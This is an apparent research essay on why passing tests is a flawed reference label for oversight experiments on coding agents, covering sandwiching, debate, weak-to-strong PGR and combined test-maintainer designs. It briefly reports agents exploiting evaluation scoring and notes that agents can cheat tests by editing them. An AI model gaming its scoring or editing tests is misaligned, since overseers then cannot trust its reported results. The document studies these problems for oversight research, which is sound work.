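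None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. That standard is severe, because each checkpoint repeats all the earlier tests and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Counting only a checkpoint's new tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%. Results on the core tests, which cover behaviour that the instructions state outright, were much better:

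| Model | Checkpoints where it passed the core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both improved on the core tests, by about 8 to 11 points from the oldest to the newest. By these quality measures, OpenAI's newer models also wrote much cleaner code than its older ones, while Anthropic's wrote slightly worse code. Code quality can therefore improve or decline as test scores rise. The companies' ranking on quality is the reverse of the one in METR's reviews, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models. All of these models predate the current leaders.

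Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during about 76%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories, and it deteriorated more often. The comparison is loose because the repositories contain different programs. The solve rate fell as the agents' code deteriorated, but later checkpoints may also have been harder, so the benchmark does not prove that poor structure caused the later failures.

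Orlanski and colleagues also tried instructions that asked for good code. These reduced verbosity at the start by up to about a third, and erosion by more in the best case, but raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% and lowered correctness by about two points. The code then deteriorated as fast as it did without the instructions. Better prompting may therefore resolve many of maintainers' complaints about a first patch, as METR expects, but not prevent the code from deteriorating over later patches.

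## Tests in the role of the expert in oversight experiments

Tests that pass bad patches make coding agents look more capable than they are. They also distort oversight experiments, which measure how well a person or a model can check an agent's work. If tests decide which judgments are correct in such an experiment, an overseer who rightly rejects a badly written patch that passes them is marked wrong.

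### The roles in a sandwiching experiment

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching as practice for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The model's ability at some task falls between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get the model to perform as well as it would under the more capable group's supervision. In Cotra's first example, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions, and then people who cannot program try to match the result by some other process.

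*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines three roles. The non-experts understand the task but cannot reliably do it or check it without help. The model has most of the necessary skill, but people cannot count on it to use that skill as intended. The experts can check the work. The non-experts may use the model and other tools, but nothing from the experts, including material the experts wrote earlier. The experts judge the result only at the end, and the experiment treats their verdict as the truth, using it as the reference label.

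The expert's label has to be more reliable than the overseer's verdict, because the experiment records every disagreement between them about a patch as a mistake by the overseer. If the overseer were right as often as the expert, half of those recorded mistakes would really be the expert's.

Bowman and colleagues left out two of their ten participants to preserve this difference in ability. One person scored 84% on exam questions without help, while the others in the same group averaged 57%. That person may already have had the knowledge that the model was supposed to supply.

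An expert can also have an advantage in time or information. For the second task in the same experiment, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Hidden tests have an advantage in information over someone reviewing a patch, because they contain expected results that the reviewer hasn't seen. The advantage disappears if the reviewer can run them.

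No experts took part in that experiment either. Bowman and colleagues instead used questions with known answers, a simplification they call "labels in place of experts". With the model's help, the participants answered 75% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 57% on their own and 66% for the model at its best. An answer key can replace an expert here because each exam question has one right answer, but there is often no single right answer about whether to merge a patch.

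Cotra wanted tasks for which no simple program could produce an adequate training signal, and called them "fuzzy". Go is a poor choice by this criterion because its rules determine who has won. Writing a patch that passes a given set of tests is a poor choice for the same reason, but writing a patch that a maintainer would merge is a good choice. Replacing the maintainer with tests therefore also changes the task, from a fuzzy one to one that a simple program can score.

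### Reference labels in experiments on code

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked when a weaker model can tell whether a stronger agent's patch resolves its issue. Their main set has 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues from SWE-bench, labeled using the benchmark's hidden tests. By those labels, 101 attempts were defective, 76 of them because the patch left something out. Six older or smaller language models acted as reviewers.

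One of the omissions is hard to see. A Django issue asked for a database lookup to reject any value other than `True` or `False`. The agent added a check for this and a test. But in Python the number 1 counts as equal to `True`, so the check lets it through, and the hidden test fails. Nine of the 32 attempts that the researchers used to design the experiment had omissions like this. The smallest reviewer, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, accepted all nine when it saw only the patch.

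Guo and colleagues also planted faults by deleting one essential piece from each of a set of official fixes, producing 34 patches with a known omission. The labels for these bad patches are therefore nearly certain, but the labels for the good patches are less so. They counted 37 unaltered official fixes as correct, which is reasonable if the question is whether the fixes resolve the issue, but maintainers might not accept all of them today.

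*CRJudgeBench* (2026) plants faults in code reviews instead of code. The valid examples are real review comments. A language model made the invalid ones by reversing what a comment claimed, swapping one name in the code for another, or attaching the comment to a different place. A judge can do well by noticing that a comment does not fit the code, without knowing whether a maintainer would care about the point it raises.

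Other experiments use debate, in which AI models argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an early version in which people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a function would give for a certain input. The correct answer was the function's actual output, so it was not open to dispute. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, partly because the models of the time could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

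*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming contest problems, with test cases to label solutions as correct or incorrect. One model wrote a solution and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Adding the critic helped the judge in one of three pairings of models on code and in both pairings on logic puzzles, compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

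Labels in such experiments can be unreliable even on what the tests are meant to check, which is whether the code works. A few months earlier, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) ran similar debates for *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, using BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. They found broken tests in 171 of the tasks and ambiguous descriptions in 208. Repairing the set raised the judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from clearer descriptions, which made the judging easier, rather than from better labels. Even so, a researcher using the original set would have blamed the judges for many errors that the flawed tasks caused.

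*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the expert with a checklist. A language model played a user who had a detailed description of a website in mind but could express only a vague wish. An interviewing model asked the user simple multiple-choice and ranking questions, and a model then wrote a requirements document. Another language model judged what share of the original description's requirements the document satisfied. With GPT-5, the share was 67% after the structured interview and 50% after free conversation. The checklist has an advantage over the overseer because it contains the user's whole intention. But it covers only what the website should do and how it should look, not how good the code is.

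In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, most of the labels for wrong patches came from the stricter SWE-ABS tests. None of these experiments had a maintainer judge whether the code was fit to merge.

### How tests can rank the worse overseer first

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 pass the tests. Maintainers would merge 30 of those 60 and none of the 40 that fail. Two overseers review all 100 patches. The careful overseer makes the same decisions the maintainers would, and the rerunner runs the tests and accepts every patch that passes.

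| | Number of patches | Accepted by the careful overseer | Accepted by the rerunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests, mergeable | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Pass the tests, not mergeable | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Fail the tests | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agreement with the maintainers** | | **100** | **70** |
| **Agreement with the tests** | | **70** | **100** |

If the tests supply the reference labels, the overseer who only reruns the tests gets a perfect score and the careful overseer appears to make 30 mistakes, so researchers relying on the experiment would recommend the worse overseer.

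A little algebra shows where the reversal comes from. Let *u* be the share of mergeable patches that an overseer accepts, *v* the share of passing but unmergeable ones, and *w* the share of failing ones. Then

agreement with the tests = 30u + 30v + 40(1 − w)

agreement with the maintainers = 30u + 30(1 − v) + 40(1 − w)

The two formulas differ only in *v*. Test labels correctly credit overseers for accepting mergeable patches and rejecting failing ones. But they also credit overseers for accepting patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would not merge, and they count rejecting those patches as an error. Test labels therefore still rank overseers correctly if all the overseers treat those patches alike.

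The invented proportions are close to METR's, where the adjusted gap was about 24 points. If no failing patch is mergeable, as METR assumes, an overseer who matched the maintainers on every patch would agree with the tests about 76% of the time. An overseer could agree with the tests more often only by accepting some patches that maintainers would refuse.

One condition in Guo and colleagues' experiment is very close to the rerunner. In it, the reviewers saw the results of the official tests, which also determined the labels. Two of the six reviewers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, classified all 122 remaining attempts correctly. The researchers describe this as an upper bound, since a reviewer in ordinary use would not have those tests. The result is a fair answer to their question of whether a weak reviewer can use decisive evidence, but it does not show that the reviewers could recognise a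 patch worth merging.

Another reviewer, Qwen-2.5-72B, rejected 15 of the 32 patches that had passed (47%), even though it saw the test results. Because the tests supply the labels, all 15 rejections count as errors. If these patches were like METR's, maintainers would refuse about 13 of the 32. The model may have rejected quite different ones, and the version of the evidence it saw included unchecked warnings that could have misled it. But nobody can tell from test labels whether a reviewer is easily confused or has high standards. In the Django experiment, most of the rejections that counted as mistakes described a real defect.

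### Random errors and one-sided errors

All labels contain some errors, and errors that fall at random do fairly little harm. Suppose a share *ε* of the labels is wrong, regardless of the patch and of what the overseer decided. An overseer whose true accuracy is *a* then appears to have an accuracy of

ε + (1 − 2ε)a

With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect overseer scores 90% and one with a true accuracy of 70% scores 66%. The better overseer still scores higher, but the difference shrinks from 30 points to 24, so the experiment needs roughly 50% more patches to measure it equally well.

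In the worked example, the tests err only by accepting patches that the maintainers would refuse, so adding more patches only increases confidence in the wrong ranking. Real tests also reject some good patches, but those errors don't cancel out the wrong acceptances, because they affect different patches.

One-sided errors also affect the assistants that overseers use. For example, a critic model might point out that the `parse_price` patch copies a rule from `strip_separators`, leading the judge to reject the patch. Because the patch passes the tests, this rejection counts as a mistake when test results are the labels. Training critics to raise the judge's measured accuracy would therefore discourage such comments, however useful a maintainer might find them.

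Wrong acceptances do particular harm when the verdicts are used as rewards. Elasky and colleagues argue that rewarding a bad answer teaches a model that flawed work is acceptable, while failing to reward a good one only withholds encouragement. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it reduced the judges' wrong acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points without making them reject many more correct answers. That is a real improvement for contest problems, because a contest solution isn't part of a larger project whose conventions it could break. On patches to a real repository, the same measure would count only the wrong acceptances that the tests can detect.

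### Performance gap recovered

A related kind of experiment replaces the human non-expert with a weak model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether a strong model could learn to do better than the weak model that taught it. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples and trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the large model on correct labels as well, which shows the best it could do. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

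PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the performance of the small model, "weak-to-strong" that of the large model taught by the small one, and "strong ceiling" that of the large model trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as with correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. When the training also favoured confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%.

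Burns and colleagues' first example of the problem is a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of code, but they did not test the method on code. Suppose researchers use the method to train a model to review the 100 patches above. The weak teacher accepts 24 of the 30 mergeable patches, 24 of the 30 that pass but are not mergeable, and 20 of the 40 that fail. It therefore agrees with the tests on 68 patches and with the maintainers on 50. Assume the ceiling model perfectly learns whichever labels it is given.

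| What the strong model learned | PGR with test labels | PGR with maintainers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainers' standard | (70 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.06 | (100 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 1 |
| To predict the test results | (100 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 1 | (70 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.40 |

When tests supply the labels, a model that agrees with the maintainers about every patch seems to have barely improved on its teacher. If the teacher had agreed with the tests on 72 patches instead of 68, the model's PGR would have been negative.

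PGR is sensitive to biased errors in the scoring labels, but random errors leave it unchanged on average and only make it less precise. Random errors multiply every difference in accuracy by 1 − 2ε, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of PGR.

A model can also learn bias. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak supervisor's mistakes are harder to deal with than uniform noise because they depend on the example. The same is true of the mistakes tests make. Patches that pass but are not mergeable share features, such as copied helpers and unneeded checks, and a model trained on test labels can learn that these features don't matter.

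The problem gets worse when someone optimises for the measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on weak-to-strong methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days. They also exploited the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and the company concluded that the main difficulty is now designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. If tests supplied the labels for patches, agents could raise the score without cheating, and the best way to do so would be to find a method that predicts test results.

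### What tests do well

Tests remain attractive for judging code because they cost very little to run and, apart from the occasional flaky test, give the same result every time. Two research groups working a year apart can therefore compare overseers against the same standard. To do this with human experts, they would need the same people in the same frame of mind.

Arguments can't change a test's result, either, though they can mislead a judge. In one of Elasky and Nakasako's experiments, two models each proposed a solution to a programming task, and a weaker model judged both. The judge endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw only the code, and 90% of the time after the two models had debated each other. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right in 11% of cases after a debate, compared with 62% when each model had argued its case separately. Elasky and Nakasako think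 the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right.

A human expert who heard the same arguments might also be misled. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats this as a general challenge for oversight, and describes how hard it is to help human judges who have seen the output of an AI they know is usually right. A test's result doesn't depend on the arguments or the AI's track record. An agent can still cheat a test, for example by editing it, so Guo and colleagues removed the agents' changes to test files before running the official tests.

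Tests can also catch small details of behaviour that people miss. Many experienced programmers would read the Django check for `True` and `False` without remembering that it also accepts the number 1.

Tests are enough if a study limits its claim to behaviour that the task specifies. Test labels fully support the claim that weak judges accept fewer contest solutions that fail the test cases when a critic helps them, but not the claim that a critic's help lets weak judges supervise software engineering. Elasky and colleagues are careful to describe code and logic as places to check the method against known answers, and they call its extension to less exact tasks a hypothesis.

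### Why maintainers should not be the only experts

Maintainers would give the right kind of label, but some of their labels would be wrong. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches. Suppose the maintainers in the worked example are equally strict, and accept 68% of the 30 mergeable patches and none of the others. The careful overseer, who judges all 100 patches correctly, would agree with them on about 90 patches and the rerunner on about 60, so the careful overseer would still rank above the rerunner.

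But an overseer who rejected every patch would agree with the strict maintainers on about 80. By the true standard, that overseer and the rerunner both get 70 right. Strict maintainers therefore introduce a one-sided error too, which favours overseers who reject too many patches.

If one maintainer labels all of a project's patches, an overseer can score well by learning that maintainer's personal taste, and another overseer that follows the project's written rules more faithfully may score worse. Having a second maintainer label some of the same patches would show how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from an overseer.

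If maintainers are harder on AI code, as many reviewers say they are, and the patches come from both humans and agents, an overseer will also score better against the maintainers' labels by spotting AI-written code. Hiding the author reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Records of real merge decisions would be even worse as labels, since projects refuse many pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code.

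A maintainer is not always the right expert. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that unit tests may not suit the task or the person who has to check the result. It suggests letting someone who ordered a web page look at the page itself instead of the code. For a small site that nobody will develop further, that person's verdict may matter more than a maintainer's.

### Designs that use both

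Tests and maintainers make different mistakes, so an experiment can use each to make up for the other's weaknesses.

Of the ways to combine tests with maintainer review, METR's requires the least reviewing. It treats code that fails the tests as wrong and asks maintainers to review only code that passes. Its five models made 475 attempts at the 95 issues and 265 passed, so the other 210 needed no review. The design also concentrates the reviews on the passes, where test labels are least reliable.

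In a set of 1,000 patches with the same proportions as the worked example, the rerunner leads the careful overseer by 30 points on test labels. If researchers can pay maintainers to review 50 of the patches, they can estimate how much each overseer's agreement with the maintainers differs from its agreement with the tests. Adding that difference to each overseer's score puts the careful overseer 30 points ahead. The standard error of that lead is about 13 points if the researchers choose the 50 patches at random from the whole set, and about 8 if they choose only from the passing patches.

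The assumption that the tests almost never fail a good patch becomes riskier as models improve, because faulty tests then account for a larger share of the failures. Researchers should therefore have maintainers also review a small random sample of failed patches and include the results in the estimate.

Tests that a model writes should be used with more caution. Guo and colleagues had a language model generate a test for each patch, and kept the test only if it failed on the old code. Of the patches that failed such a test, 82% were defective, while only 30% of those that passed were acceptable. About 30% of all the patches that changed any code were acceptable, so knowing that a patch had passed was almost no help to the reviewer. Even a failure was only moderately informative, and the percentages for failing and passing patches both come from about twenty patches at most.

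Researchers can save money by having maintainers review only the patches on which an overseer and the tests disagree. Debates have helped to find faulty labels in this way, and Elasky and colleagues built their repaired version of BigCodeBench from mismatches between tests and descriptions that the debates had exposed. But this method can be unfair when it is used to score overseers. The careful overseer disagrees with the tests 30 times, and the maintainers would correct all 30 labels. The rerunner never disagrees, so if each overseer's disagreements affect only that overseer's score, both score 100. Researchers can avoid this by applying every corrected label to all the overseers, although a wrong label still stays uncorrected if no overseer questioned it.

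Mixing golden patches in with the agents' patches can show how strict the maintainers are, if they treat human and AI code alike, but not how often they accept a bad patch.

Planted omissions like Guo and colleagues' could be used to measure how often a maintainer rejects good fixes and how often they accept incomplete ones. The maintainer would review a mix of official fixes, some intact and others missing an essential piece. Researchers could also plant quality faults, for example by replacing a call to an existing helper with a copy of its code. All the tests would still pass, and only a reader who knew the repository would notice. This approach assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as the ones agents produce. A deleted branch in an otherwise polished human patch may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own omission.

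Another improvement is to report correctness and mergeability separately. Suppose that 10 of the 30 patches that pass but are not mergeable are wrong, while the other 20 work but are badly written. An overseer that judges only correctness, and does so perfectly, accepts 50 patches. It agrees with the tests on 90 patches and with the maintainers on 80, and neither figure shows that it made no errors. With separate labels, the overseer would score 100% on correctness, and the results would also show that it accepted all 20 badly written patches.

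This works only if the maintainers can tell the two kinds of fault apart. Unlike METR's maintainers, they should be able to run the code and mark every fault they find, not just the main one. They should also be able to label a patch "undecided" when neither the issue nor the repository makes the intended behaviour clear.

Researchers can use rubrics to label far more patches than maintainers could read, as long as maintainers who did not write the criteria review a random sample without seeing the rubric's labels. The sample shows how often the rubric accepts patches that maintainers would reject and rejects patches they would accept, and researchers can correct the overseers' scores accordingly. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they asked people to score some of the finished websites. The human judges agreed with the language model that the structured interview had produced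 better sites. However, they scored only the sites that ran successfully, so their scores provide little evidence about the rest.

A validated rubric is reliable only for patches like those in the sample. If its error rates differ between agents, as Fiedler found for language models judging biology answers, applying a single correction to all of them can again rank the overseers in the wrong order. The overseers also must not see the rubric. An overseer who could apply it directly would, like the rerunner, get a perfect score that shows only that the overseer and the label used the same criteria.
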